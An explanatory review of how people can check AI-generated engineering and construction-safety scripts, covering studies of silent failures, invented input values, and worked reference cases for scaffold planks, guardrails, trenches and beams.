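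A classroom experiment with faulty programs suggests why planted errors might be easier than natural ones. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 beginners at the University of Auckland programming tasks to solve by prompting an AI model, GPT-4o-mini. Their system usually replaced a correct program with a version containing a small bug, but it left programs that were already wrong unchanged. After the first faulty program in a session, students succeeded at their next attempt 90 percent of the time if the bug was planted and 51 percent if it was natural.

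Pădurean and colleagues caution against reading this as purely a difference in difficulty, because the planted bugs were only in programs that were otherwise correct, while natural bugs often came from a misunderstanding in the prompt and needed larger changes. The same is likely true of building checks, where a planted violation is typically one clear fault in a model the analyst understands, but a real one may involve an exception the analyst has never heard of.

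The Auckland students also had an advantage over the Houston students because they saw which tests had failed, so they knew that something was wrong. The experiment measured how well they repaired faults, and finding a fault in a script that appears to work is harder.

### Whether beginners can read the script

Reading the script could uncover many errors that checking the flagged doors would miss, such as a line that skips doors without a width. But few beginners can read generated code well enough to rely on this.

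In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student read a description of a small program and predicted what it should output for three inputs. The student then read AI-generated code for that program and predicted what the code would actually output. Students made all three predictions correctly for 95 of 160 descriptions but only 52 of 160 pieces of code.

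They did worse when the code was wrong, which is when reading it matters most. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. They think the students worked out what the program was meant to do and assumed that it did so, even though the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs. An analyst who wrote the prompt is at least as likely to make this mistake, because they have an even clearer idea of what the script is supposed to do.

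The code in that experiment came from Code Llama, which was already old by 2025. Current models make far fewer mistakes in such small programs, but that does not make their code easier to read. More than half of the students came across Python features they had never seen, mostly compact expressions that professional programmers use all the time.

People may also understand code less well when they use AI to produce it than when they write it themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computing students built a small browser game. The researchers randomly gave them either a coding agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. The agent group met more of the game's requirements but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. Comprehension was lowest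 among those who pasted in the task description and accepted the agent's edits automatically.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar gap among 55 first-year students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on programming tasks, against 69 percent for those using ordinary web search. Immediately afterwards, however, the ChatGPT group could answer only 41 percent of questions about the work, against 53 percent for the search group. Both experiments are better evidence than the Houston comparison that AI can improve people's work without improving their understanding of it, but they measured understanding of program code, whereas the Houston scores concern building rules.

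Experience helps, though it may take years. In a survey of programmers, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that 25 percent read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. The share was 10 to 13 percent among those with up to seven years of experience and at least half among those with eight or more. The 14 students in *Observing Without Doing* (2025) most often verified AI-generated code by running and testing it, and less often by reading it line by line. For a building check, this is sensible if the students test the script on elements with known answers, because running it only on the clinic would just show them whether it crashes.

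Asking an AI to explain the code does not reliably improve an analyst's understanding of it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared how well people understood code with and without AI assistance. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz with assistance and 3.23 without it. Scores were high in both conditions, so the code may have been too easy for assistance to make a difference.

### What the authors propose for teaching

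In the journal version, Sahraoui and colleagues suggest several changes that they have not tested. Other experiments give some idea of how well these changes might work.

One proposal is to have students explain the generated script step by step. Students who cannot read Python could instead judge an explanation in ordinary language. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried this with ten marketing and sales professionals, who reviewed AI-written explanations of eight data analyses. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate each method in their own words and offered a bonus to those who found the most flaws. The participants still missed serious flaws, and they overlooked missing steps more often than explicit errors.

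This result is discouraging for building checks, where the missing step may involve the sloping corridor or the skipped door. The layout of the explanation made some difference. In one task, the AI was supposed to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten participants noticed this when the explanation was in paragraphs, and eight of nine in a second survey noticed it when the explanation was divided into clear steps. The new layout helped little with most of the other flaws.

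Sahraoui and colleagues also propose that students validate "a subset of AI-identified violations" by hand. Taken literally, this is the check they already taught, applied to fewer items, and it would still find none of the 15 missed doors. Elsewhere they suggest manual checks on "selected elements", which is better advice if the selection includes elements that passed. A student with time for 30 doors might check ten flagged ones and 20 unflagged ones of different types.

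Another suggestion is to have students write out what a provision means in plain language before they prompt the AI. Of the proposals, this is the most likely to catch a misread rule, if an instructor independently checks the student's explanation before the student goes on.

Finally, they recommend grading students on validation and finding errors, not just on producing a script that runs. This seems practical even in a large course, since 897 of the 917 students in the Auckland lab solved at least two of the five tasks, which was enough for credit. A building course could give every student the same faulty script and a clinic model with 40 known violations. The instructor could then count how many of the missed doors each student found, a figure that neither version of the Houston study includes.

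## A test of 450 generated construction-safety scripts

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) counted silent failures among construction-safety scripts, meaning scripts that ran without an error but applied the wrong rule. ("Vibe coding" means getting software from an AI model by describing it, usually without reading the code.) Neither the door-width study nor the Houston class made this count. Uddin collected 450 Python scripts for jobs such as checking scaffolds, guardrails and trenches, ran each one in isolation, and had an AI model grade it against the construction rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Of the 450 scripts, 384 ran, and 174 of those (45.3 percent) were silent failures.

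### Prompts in three invented voices

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote 150 prompts for the study, 50 each in the voice of a safety manager, a foreman and a worker. No real foreman or worker took part. The safety manager's prompts are formal and cite sections of the OSHA rules. The foreman's are hurried and cite nothing, but usually describe the situation, such as a 15-foot trench that may need a shield. The worker's are the vaguest, and by design they leave out numbers that the calculation needs.

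Uddin sent each prompt once to each of three models and made no repairs to the scripts that came back:

| AI model | Scripts that ran (of 150) | Silent failures | Silent-failure rate | Ran with correct logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% | 66 |
| All three | 384 | 174 | 45.3% | 210 |

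GPT-4o mini wrote the most scripts that ran and also the most that were wrong. It would have ranked first by Madireddy and colleagues' success rate, which measures only whether a script runs.

Uddin largely dismisses Claude's lower rate because so few of its scripts ran. But the rate is a share of the scripts that ran, so having fewer of them does not automatically lower it. The rate could be misleadingly low if Claude's scripts crashed mostly on the harder tasks, a possibility Uddin does not examine.

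Uddin counts a script as a silent failure if its logic is wrong. This includes scripts that call something dangerous safe, scripts that require too much strength, and scripts that reach the right verdict by a wrong method. Uddin does not separate missed violations from false alarms. Another 142 of the 450 scripts gave no clear verdict, for example by printing a maximum load but not whether the actual load exceeded it.

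### Values that nobody measured

Most of the scripts relied on site values that the AI had made up, such as the soil type of a trench. The share was 64.7 percent for the safety manager's prompts, 82.0 percent for the foreman's and 87.3 percent for the worker's.

Invented values were about 1.3 times as common in the foreman's scripts as in the safety manager's. Uddin describes the foreman's prompts as about 2.5 times more likely to produce them, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1, for the foreman and about 1.8 to 1 for the safety manager.

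None of these figures shows how often an AI model would invent values without being told to. Uddin told the models to supply "realistic test variables" for any missing information and not to write scripts that ask the user for input. A script that did ask would have crashed, because the test environment blocked typed input. The grader counted a made-up site value against a script unless the script warned the user or stopped, so scripts that followed the instructions tended to get bad marks.

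The comparison between voices is fairer because all three had the same instructions. But Uddin left numbers out of the worker's prompts, so it is no surprise that the models made up more of them. The voices also differed in formality, detail and use of citations, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

Made-up values are harmless in some scripts. A safety manager who asks for a general scaffold calculator expects sample numbers in it and will replace them. But a worker who asks whether "this guardrail" is strong enough gets an answer about a guardrail the AI made up. An analyst can catch this without reading the code by having the script print each input and whether it came from the prompt, a measurement or the AI's own assumption.

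### The scaffold plank

In one prompt, a foreman asked for a phone tool to work out whether scaffold planks would break with two men on them. The script used assumed values of 180 lb for each man's weight and 500 lb for the plank's capacity. It compared the total weight of 360 lb with that capacity and reported that the planks were safe for two people.

OSHA requires a scaffold component to support its own weight and at least four times the maximum intended load. Four times 360 lb is 1,440 lb, nearly three times what this plank can hold. Under the same rule, the plank could carry only 125 lb, less than one of the men weighs.

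The foreman asked whether the planks would break and did not mention OSHA, so comparing the load with the strength reasonably answers the literal question. The script's error was labeling the planks safe. An analyst who knows the 4:1 factor would notice this quickly. One who doesn't might compare the same two numbers by hand and share the error.

Extreme test values would not expose the fault. With the same two men, the script correctly rejects a 300-lb plank and correctly accepts a 2,000-lb one. It is wrong only for strengths from about 360 lb up to just under 1,440 lb. The best reference cases are therefore a 1,439-lb plank, which a script should reject, and a 1,440-lb plank, which it should accept. The faulty script accepts both. This pair would expose almost any wrong cutoff, because a script would accept the first plank if its cutoff were too low and reject the second if it were too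 high.

A script with 1,440 hard-coded could still pass this test. A second pair with a different load rules that out. For one 200 lb worker, a plank that can hold 799 lb should fail and one that can hold 800 lb should pass.

These thresholds are simplified, because they leave out the plank's own weight and anything the men carry. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2013) explained that the intended load includes tools, equipment and materials, and that the component's own weight comes on top of four times that load. Suppose the plank weighs 50 lb and each man carries 20 lb of tools. The intended load is then 400 lb, and the plank must be able to hold

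4 × 400 + 50 = 1,650 lb

including its own weight. A script that multiplied only the men's body weights by four would pass a 1,500-lb plank that breaks the rule.

OSHA revised the letter in 2020 because the original had confused people in the scaffold industry about which loads to count. When the letter first appeared, a separate definition for workplaces outside construction included the scaffold's weight in the load before multiplying by four. Under that definition, the same plank would have to support 4 × 450 = 1,800 lb. An analyst has to determine which definition applies before choosing test values, or the reference cases will be wrong too.

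### The guardrail with the right verdict

In one prompt, a worker asked whether a guardrail was strong enough to lean on. The script used made-up values of 500 newtons (about 112 lb) for the rail's strength and 70 kg (about 154 lb) for the worker's weight. Because the weight exceeded the strength, the script reported that the guardrail was not strong enough.

That verdict is correct, but the reason is wrong. According to OSHA's online guide, the *Construction eTool*, the rail must withstand at least 200 pounds of force applied within 2 inches of its top edge. This requirement does not depend on the worker's weight. Uddin classed the script as a silent failure because it would approve the same weak rail for a lighter worker.

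The first row below is the script's own example, and the other four are reference cases:

| Rail strength (lb) | Worker's weight (lb) | Correct verdict on strength | Script's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 154 | too weak | too weak |
| 112 | 110 | too weak | strong enough |
| 199 | 154 | too weak | strong enough |
| 200 | 154 | strong enough | strong enough |
| 200 | 220 | strong enough | too weak |

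The second and third rows show missed violations, and the last shows a false alarm. In the other two rows, the script's result matches the rule by coincidence.

Such coincidences are common. If an analyst kept the 154-lb worker and tested every whole-number rail strength from 1 to 400 lb, the script would be wrong only from 155 to 199 lb. It would give the correct verdict in 355 of 400 tests, or 89 percent. One correct verdict is very weak evidence that the script applies the right rule, and even many tests can miss the fault if none falls in that range.

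A quicker test is to change the worker's weight and keep the same rail. If the verdict changes, the script is using a quantity that the rule ignores. The analyst doesn't need to remember the 200-lb limit for this test, but does need to know that the limit is the same for every worker. Someone who asks whether a rail will hold "if I lean on it" may well believe that the limit depends on their weight.

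Rounding in unit conversion can cause a mistake at the threshold. The regulation gives the limit as 200 pounds, with 890 newtons in brackets, but 200 pounds is 889.6 newtons. If someone corrected the script by comparing the rail's rating in newtons with 890, it would reject a rail rated at exactly 200 pounds. This mistake would show up in a test at 200 pounds but not in one at 210.

The rule also limits how far the rail can sag. Under the 200-lb force, the top edge must stay at least 39 inches above the walking surface, so a rail that holds but sags to 38 inches should fail. The published description of the script doesn't mention this check. An analyst can find conditions like this by reading the whole section of the regulation before choosing test values. The current version is on eCFR's *Fall protection systems criteria and practices*.

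### The ten-foot trench

In the third example, the safety manager wrote a much more careful prompt, which asked for a module to verify trench protection "based on soil type and depth" and cited the exact clause, 1926.652(a)(1). The script tested a 10-foot-deep trench in Type B soil, one of OSHA's soil classes, and reported that the trench needed no protective system.

The clause, as FindLaw prints it, requires protection against cave-ins in every excavation unless it is entirely in stable rock, or it is less than 5 feet deep and a competent person has examined the ground and found no indication of a potential cave-in. The script instead used soil-specific depth thresholds that are not in the clause, requiring protection only in excavations deeper than 10 feet in Type B soil and deeper than 5 feet in Type A soil.

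The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by asking for a check by soil type. The cited clause distinguishes only between stable rock and all other ground, so the AI may have made up a depth for each soil type to fit the request. Soil type does matter elsewhere in the standard, for example in deciding how steeply to slope the sides of a trench.

These are reference cases for Type B soil, with the script's verdicts worked out from the triggers that Uddin reports:

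| Depth | What the examination found | Is protection required? | Script's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ft 11 in | No sign of a cave-in | No | No |
| 4 ft 11 in | Signs of a possible cave-in | Yes | No |
| 5 ft | No sign of a cave-in | Yes | No |
| 10 ft | No sign of a cave-in | Yes | No |
| 10 ft 1 in | No sign of a cave-in | Yes | Yes |

An analyst who tested the script on a 3-foot trench and a 15-foot trench, both with no sign of a cave-in, would get two correct answers and might stop testing.

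A test at exactly 5 feet is worth including for every soil type. The exception covers trenches of *less than* 5 feet, so a trench of exactly 5 feet needs protection. For Type A soil, the script requires protection only at *more than* 5 feet, so it wrongly clears that trench even though it uses the right number. Tests at 4 and 6 feet would not reveal this error.

The two trenches of 4 feet 11 inches test for a missing input. They have the same depth and soil but need different verdicts, so a script that reads only depth and soil type must get one of them wrong. If nobody has examined the ground, the exception does not apply, and the script should report that an examination is necessary instead of clearing the trench. A 12-foot excavation entirely in stable rock tests for false alarms, because a script should not flag it.

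### How reliable the 45.3 percent is

Uddin, an authorized OSHA Outreach Trainer, checked these three examples against the text of the regulations, so they are solid evidence of how such scripts can fail. The total of 174 is less certain because it depends on an AI grader.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the prompts, also graded the scripts. It received each prompt, script and output but no text from the OSHA rules, so it relied on what it had learned in training. Uddin acknowledges that some of the supposed failures may reflect gaps in the grader's knowledge. The grader could also pass a wrong threshold because it had learned the same one in training.

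As a check, two software developers graded a random 90 of the 450 scripts with the same marking scheme. Uddin measured how far they and the AI agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.84, which is high on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But neither developer was a specialist in construction safety, and three graders can agree on a verdict that an OSHA inspector would reject. Uddin also reports a single kappa for all five items in the marking scheme, some as easy as whether a script asks for typed input. Agreement may have been lower on the hardest item, whether the safety logic was correct.

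Grader errors could make the measured silent-failure rate of 45.3 percent too high or too low. If the grader wrongly failed one in five correct scripts and made no other mistakes, the true rate *p* would satisfy *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.453, so *p* would be about 32 percent. If the grader instead missed one in five faulty scripts, then 0.8*p* = 0.453, and *p* would be about 57 percent. Uddin's confidence interval of 40.3 to 50.4 percent does not account for such errors, because it reflects only the chance variation in a sample of 384 scripts.

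Even at 32 percent, nobody should use such a script on a building site without checking it. The exact figure matters more for comparisons, such as whether newer models do better.

### Results from newer models

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. All three were small, inexpensive models even when they were released. Uddin chose them because people on a building site were likely to use the free versions of popular AI products. A current model would very probably get the 4:1 factor for scaffolds right, and it could test a script before returning it. Uddin recommends repeating the study with newer models. For now, the closest evidence comes from other engineering tasks.

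In the most similar task, set in July 2026, Anand and colleagues had AI models write scripts for ten building rules and compared the scripts' verdicts with an expert's labels on 270 elements. When a single AI agent worked from the rule alone, the average accuracy across four models was 47 percent. When several agents worked in a fixed loop and could test each draft on a separate set of labeled elements, the average rose to 85 percent, and the strongest model, GPT-5.5, reached 97.6 percent. Every model gained at least 24 percentage points over the single-agent setup, so GPT-5.5 cannot have scored much above 74 percent in that setup.

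Those labeled elements are reference cases, and much of the improvement came from them. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7 percent as a single agent once it received its script's scores on them. But GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model that runs on local hardware, fell from 48 to 17 percent when it received the same feedback as a single agent, and it recovered only in the loop.

The 97.6 percent accuracy and the 45.3 percent silent-failure rate are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of elements and the second is a share of scripts. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on six of the ten rules and one mistake on each of the other four. On the parking-bay size rule, for example, its script got 26 of 27 bays right. Under Uddin's standard, any wrong logic makes a script a failure, so up to four of these ten scripts would count as silent failures.

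That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5, because Anand and colleagues included unusual elements to catch shortcuts. For example, one parking bay on a 25-degree slope is 5.05 m long, above the 4.8 m minimum, but only about 4.6 m long on a flat plan. However, they scored the best version of the script from each run, and an analyst without the expert's answers would not know which version that was.

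*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examined input files that AI models wrote for physics simulations. Among the files that ran, 41 percent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60 percent of those by DeepSeek V4 Flash contained at least one confirmed departure from the requested problem. Nearly all the faulty files had errors in the physics, such as a wrong coefficient or a wrong condition at the edge of the object. These rates are close to Uddin's, even though the models are newer. However, a simulation has many more settings to get right than a check of a plank.

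The measurements an AI sees before it finishes seem to matter as much as the choice of model. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), AI agents made parts with computer-aided design software. In the main set of tests, silent-failure rates depended on whether an agent could declare a part done without having seen measurements of its final shape. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V3.2 was wrong in 11 of the 34 cases where it said it had finished. Many of the faulty parts also had a wrong overall dimension, which an ordinary inspection would catch.

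Longer jobs are still difficult for the best models. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 85 professional engineering tasks, such as designing a roof deck or checking a cost estimate against drainage plans. Tasks came with an average of 61 project files. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a mean score of 50.6 percent. Many tasks award partial credit, so this score is not the percentage of designs that were correct. Han and colleagues also report that leading models have nearly mastered older engineering tests, most of which are short problems with all the information in the prompt. A plank check would be that kind of problem if the prompt supplied every weight, but the foreman's prompt gave no weights and didn't mention a rule.

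### A calculator with the rules already checked

Uddin proposes that experts, rather than AI models, should write the safety calculations. The experts would program each OSHA formula once, check it, and put it in a calculator that the AI cannot change. The AI would only read the user's request, choose the right calculation and extract the inputs.

In the foreman's plank example, the AI would identify a scaffold-load question and extract "two workers". It would have to mark the weights and plank strength as missing. The calculator would then not run, and the foreman would be asked for the missing values. Once he had entered them, another layer would check that they were complete and plausible and compare the result with the regulatory threshold. The final message would show "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", the clause that applies and the inputs used.

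This should prevent the 1:1 comparison and make checking easier for someone who cannot program. A foreman who can't easily judge a page of Python can still see that the message shows 180 lb when one of his men weighs 240 lb.

The AI could still choose the wrong calculation or read a trench's width as its depth, and a plausible wrong number would pass a range check. The foreman could still overstate the strength of an old plank. If the experts left the plank's own weight out of the formula, every user would get the same wrong threshold, so there is reason to run the threshold cases on the calculator before anyone relies on it. This takes far less work than testing a new script for every request.

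Like much commercial checking software, the calculator would also cover only the rules that someone had programmed. Anand and colleagues' method could reduce this problem, since an AI could write each calculation in advance and experts could test it on labeled cases before locking the code. Their scripts needed a written interpretation of each rule and a set of expert labels, and the researchers did not include the work of preparing these in their costs.

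Uddin has not built the calculator and describes its benefits as design objectives. The article suggests testing it directly by sending the same 150 prompts through a prototype and comparing its rates of invented values, silent failures and missing verdicts with those of the original scripts.

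## Generated structural analyses checked by hand calculation and known cases

Engineers use structural analysis to calculate how a structure responds to its loads: the forces at its supports, the bending in its members and how far they move. A script for this work returns numbers as well as a verdict, and an engineer can often work out some of the same numbers by hand. Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University write in Structure magazine that engineers analysed most buildings and bridges by hand until about 1980. Engineers now use hand calculation mainly to spot-check computer results, and they can check a generated script in the same way.

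A hand calculation is only partly independent of the script it checks. Coding mistakes in the script cannot carry over into it, but it reuses the analyst's assumptions about the structure, such as which loads act on a beam and whether its ends can rotate.

### A beam worked by hand

Suppose a steel floor beam spans 6 m between two walls. It is simply supported, meaning the walls hold its ends up but let them rotate. The floor load is 2.5 kN/m² and the beams are 4 m apart, so each metre of beam carries 2.5 × 4 = 10 kN, ignoring the beam's own weight. The beam's stiffness depends on the steel's modulus of elasticity, *E* (200 GPa), and the cross-section's moment of inertia, *I* (3,000 cm⁴). The beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, or 24 mm.

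With a load *w* of 10 kN/m and a span *L* of 6 m, the total load is 60 kN. By symmetry, each wall pushes up with half of that, 30 kN, and these upward forces are called the reactions.

The bending moment is the turning effect that the beam must resist at a given point. At midspan, the reaction *wL*/2 acts upward at a distance of *L*/2. The load on that half of the beam, also *wL*/2, acts downward at an average distance of *L*/4. The moment is therefore

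M = (wL/2)(L/2) − (wL/2)(L/4) = wL²/8 = 10 × 6² ÷ 8 = 45 kN·m

The sag, or deflection, takes one more step. Between the wall and midspan, the moment rises along a parabola from zero to *wL*²/8. The area under this curve is two-thirds of its height times its base, or *wL*³/24, and the centre of that area lies 5*L*/16 from the wall. Because the beam is level at midspan, the moment-area method gives the deflection by multiplying these two quantities and dividing by *EI*:

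δ = (wL³/24)(5L/16) ÷ EI = 5wL⁴/(384EI)

An analyst who doubts this formula can confirm it by deriving it by hand. Dr. Drang (2026) lists twelve ways to do so in *Areas of my expertise*, a post on an engineering blog.

In newtons and millimetres, the load is 10 N/mm, the span 6,000 mm, *E* 200,000 N/mm² and *I* 30,000,000 mm⁴. The result is

δ = 5 × 10 × 6,000⁴ ÷ (384 × 200,000 × 30,000,000) ≈ 28.1 mm

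This exceeds 24 mm, so a correct script should report that the beam is too flexible.

### Three mistakes in the script

Suppose the generated script contains one of three mistakes. It might use the floor load of 2.5 kN/m² as if it were 2.5 kN per metre of beam. It might convert *I* from cm⁴ to mm⁴ by multiplying by 100,000 instead of 10,000. Or it might treat the beam's ends as fixed, so that they cannot rotate.

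| Script | Each reaction (kN) | Midspan moment (kN·m) | Deflection (mm) | Within 24 mm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 45 | 28.1 | No |
| Floor load used as load per metre | 7.5 | 11.25 | 7.0 | Yes |
| *I* ten times too large | 30 | 45 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Fixed ends | 30 | 15 | 5.6 | Yes |

All three are silent failures that make a beam appear to pass when it fails.

The quickest check is to add up the reactions. With the wrong floor load they come to 15 kN, while the floor plan gives 2.5 × 4 × 6 = 60 kN. The analyst has to work out the 60 kN separately from the script, because a total load printed by the script would also be 15 kN and would match the reactions despite the error.

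The moments show that the script has wrongly fixed the ends of a simply supported beam. It gives 15 kN·m at midspan, where the correct value is 45 kN·m, and 30 kN·m at each wall, where the moment should be zero. Adding up the reactions does not reveal the error, because they total 60 kN either way.

The wrong *I* affects only the deflection. Analysts often judge a deflection by its order of magnitude, and according to the online textbook chapter *Beam theory*, beams in use seldom sag by more than roughly the span divided by 300, or 20 mm here. An analyst who used this figure only as a ceiling would question the correct 28.1 mm and accept the wrong 2.8 mm. A rough estimate works better. *wL*⁴/*EI* is about 2,200 mm, and dividing by 77 (roughly 384/5) gives a little under 30 mm, so 2.8 mm cannot be right.

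Limiting cases help when there is no short formula. If the beam were part of a symmetrical frame, the columns would partly restrain its ends, and the midspan moment would depend on the columns' stiffness. The moment would still have to lie between 15 kN·m, for columns that allow no rotation, and 45 kN·m, for columns that offer no resistance. The analyst can check that the script's answer falls in this range, then make the columns very flexible and see whether the answer approaches 45 kN·m.

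None of these checks would reveal an error the analyst made in both the prompt and the hand calculation, such as leaving out a heavy partition.

In *ChatGPT and beam bending* (2023), Dr. Drang asked ChatGPT for the midspan deflection of a 24-foot steel beam. ChatGPT correctly gave this formula but mixed feet with inches and pounds with thousands of pounds, then got the arithmetic wrong as well. Its answer was 1.79 inches, and the correct one was 5.15. Current models should rarely make this mistake, but it shows the weakness of judging an answer by whether it looks reasonable. The wrong answer was more believable than the correct one, because a deflection of 5.15 inches is 1/56 of the span, far more than anyone would accept in a floor.

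### ChatGPT against hand calculation

Most real structures are harder to analyse because they are statically indeterminate, so the forces depend on the stiffness of each part as well as on the loads. Dowell and Shajihan gave ChatGPT five such problems, using versions of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest public model. They supplied a screenshot of each problem and a drawing of the structure, with the instruction "Think thoroughly, satisfy governing physics and compatibility requirements, and solve this." They ran each problem three times and passed no information between attempts.

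GPT-5 read the drawings correctly, including the lengths, loads, supports and relative stiffnesses. It then wrote and ran a Python program, usually using a textbook method such as moment distribution. But its answers were often wrong, and some were far off. It could solve a problem on one attempt and get it wrong on another, and on one problem it used a different method each time. The article's conclusions describe these errors but give no error rate.

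Dowell and Shajihan also checked the hand answers. Whenever ChatGPT disagreed with one, they solved the problem again by hand using a different method, and they confirmed all five answers with a closed-form method Dowell had developed. This is much stronger evidence than repeating the same calculation, because a mistake in one method is unlikely to produce the same wrong number in another.

The engineers did not intervene after the first prompt. They believe guiding ChatGPT would have produced correct answers more consistently, but they did not test this. An analyst without the hand answers could still detect some errors by comparing repeated attempts, because three different results mean that at least two are wrong, although three matching results could all contain the same mistake.

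Since GPT-5 read the drawings correctly and left the arithmetic to Python, many of its errors probably arose when it set up the equations. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and probably make fewer such errors. Dowell and Shajihan recommend that engineers use AI to prepare the input for an established analysis program, where they can inspect the materials, supports and loads before running the analysis.

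### The Institution's guidance

*Calculation models*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, gives six principles for using AI models in calculations. Engineers should expect about as much from a model as from an inexperienced junior. Their prompts should state the country, type of structure and materials, ask for one step at a time, specify the form of the answer, and tell the model that a person will do the calculation. Engineers should then review and challenge what the model produces.

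For the floor beam, an engineer following this advice would ask only for the deflection formula, a definition of every term and a reference for the formula. The engineer would look up the formula, put in the numbers by hand and confirm the result with a simplified check. For a design rule, the reference should include the clause and equation number, because a model can produce an equation that is not in the standard.

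Dr. Drang's second test shows why it matters to look up the source. In *ChatGPT and beam bending redux* (2025), ChatGPT gave the correct formula for the tip deflection of a cantilever (a beam held at one end only) with a load *P* at its midpoint: 5*PL*³/(48*EI*). Asked to explain, it produced a derivation with the wrong bending moments, flagged the mismatch with its answer, and changed the answer to 11*PL*³/(48*EI*). It also cited a table in a well-known handbook that has nothing to do with beams. A hand check would have exposed the error in the derivation, because nothing loads the outer half of this cantilever and the moment there must be zero, whereas ChatGPT gave it as *P*(*L* − *x*), where *x* is the distance from the fixed end.

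The principle that a person should do the calculation is the most dated. The Institution of Structural Engineers supports it with GPT-4's description, from June 2025, of how unreliable AI models are at arithmetic, but models now use a program for arithmetic, as GPT-5 did. The advice to review and challenge the output is less dated, because GPT-5's program could calculate accurately from the wrong equations.

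The guidance also says that a checking engineer should treat the work as if a graduate had done it, be familiar with the calculation, and not rely on an AI model as an independent checker. For the more demanding checks on British road structures, the Institution wants the software to be independent as well as the people. Designers should record which AI model they used, and the checker should avoid that model and any tool built on it.

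### Scripts that run in an established solver

A generated script can also pass the structural calculations to a solver, an analysis program that engineers already use and test. Liang, Kalaleh and Mei (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis*, had AI models write scripts for OpenSeesPy, the Python version of the widely used solver OpenSees. Their system, built on GPT-4o, solved all the test problems. GPT-4 solved 85 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 80 percent and Llama-3.3 30 percent. Special instructions improved performance by 30 percent on asymmetrical structures, so describing the structure correctly still mattered even with a reliable solver.

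Avila, Ilbay and Rivera (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming in Structural Analysis*, left the AI less to write. GPT-4 extracted the dimensions, materials and loads from a prompt, and fixed program modules built the model and ran it in OpenSees. The researchers also modelled the same four concrete frames by hand in OpenSees and in ETABS, a commercial program. The table gives the largest differences from ETABS:

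| Quantity | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with OpenSees |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum displacement | 481.6% | under 3% |
| Total earthquake force at the base | 43.6% | under 0.03% |
| Time for one natural sway | 35.7% | 1.4% |

The displacement differences reach 2.8 percent, although the abstract gives a figure under 1.5 percent. Most of the displacement difference probably comes from differences between the two programs, because the AI-assisted results were almost identical to those from the hand-built OpenSees models.

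GPT-4 alone underestimated the earthquake force in all four frames, by 28 to 44 percent. A hand check would have caught this, because an engineer could multiply the building's weight by the coefficient for this force. *Toward Responsible AI in High-Stakes Domains* (2025), which describes the study's data, reports that the prompt included that coefficient.

Agreement with ETABS verifies the analysis but does not validate the prompt. If the prompt had given half the real floor load, all three models would have used that load and the differences would still have been small.

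### Three layers of checks

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separately checks the solver, the structural model and the finished design. An AI model proposes the dimensions and materials, and fixed code runs the analysis in OpenSeesPy.

The first layer tests the solver, and the code that controls it, on ten structures with known answers. Four are single-span beams, for which the results must be within 1 percent of the textbook solution. The other six are continuous beams (which run over more than two supports), trusses and frames, for which the results must be within 2 or 3 percent of a reference value, usually from a separate model in the commercial program ANSYS. The tests run again whenever someone changes this code.

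All ten cases passed. The published results also show why a reference case should test more than one quantity. Three of the four single-span beams have the same maximum moment, 45 kN·m, and the same stress, 2.5 MPa. If the code confused a uniform load with a concentrated one, only the deflection would reveal the error, since it is 1.04 mm under the uniform load and 0.83 mm under the concentrated one.

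This layer would catch a wrong conversion of *I* in the fixed code, because the deflections would be out by a factor of ten. It would not catch the AI reading the wrong load from a prompt, since the test cases come with correct loads. Nor would it catch bad data that the test cases never use. In April 2026, for example, CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) described a steel section with erroneous data. (CROSS, short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, is a confidential reporting system for the construction industry.)

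The second layer examines the model before each analysis. Automatic checks confirm that it contains nodes (the points where members meet), has at least one restraint and carries a load. These checks can pass an unstable model, since even a simple beam in two dimensions needs three restraints to stay in place. The system then shows the user a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation.

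The floor beam with fixed ends would pass the automatic checks. A user might notice the wrong supports in the drawing, or a load of 2.5 kN/m where there should be 10. But a user who believed that the ends were fixed would confirm the drawing. Checking the drawing also depends on people looking carefully. The main experiment did not test whether they do, because Luo and colleagues replaced the user's decisions with scripted default choices to make the runs repeatable.

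The third layer compares the results with limits from Chinese design standards, including a maximum stress and, for a simply supported beam, a maximum deflection of 1/250 of the span. If a design fails, the system sends the AI the limit that was exceeded and the size of the excess, and the AI revises the design, up to ten times. A further step tries to improve designs that comply.

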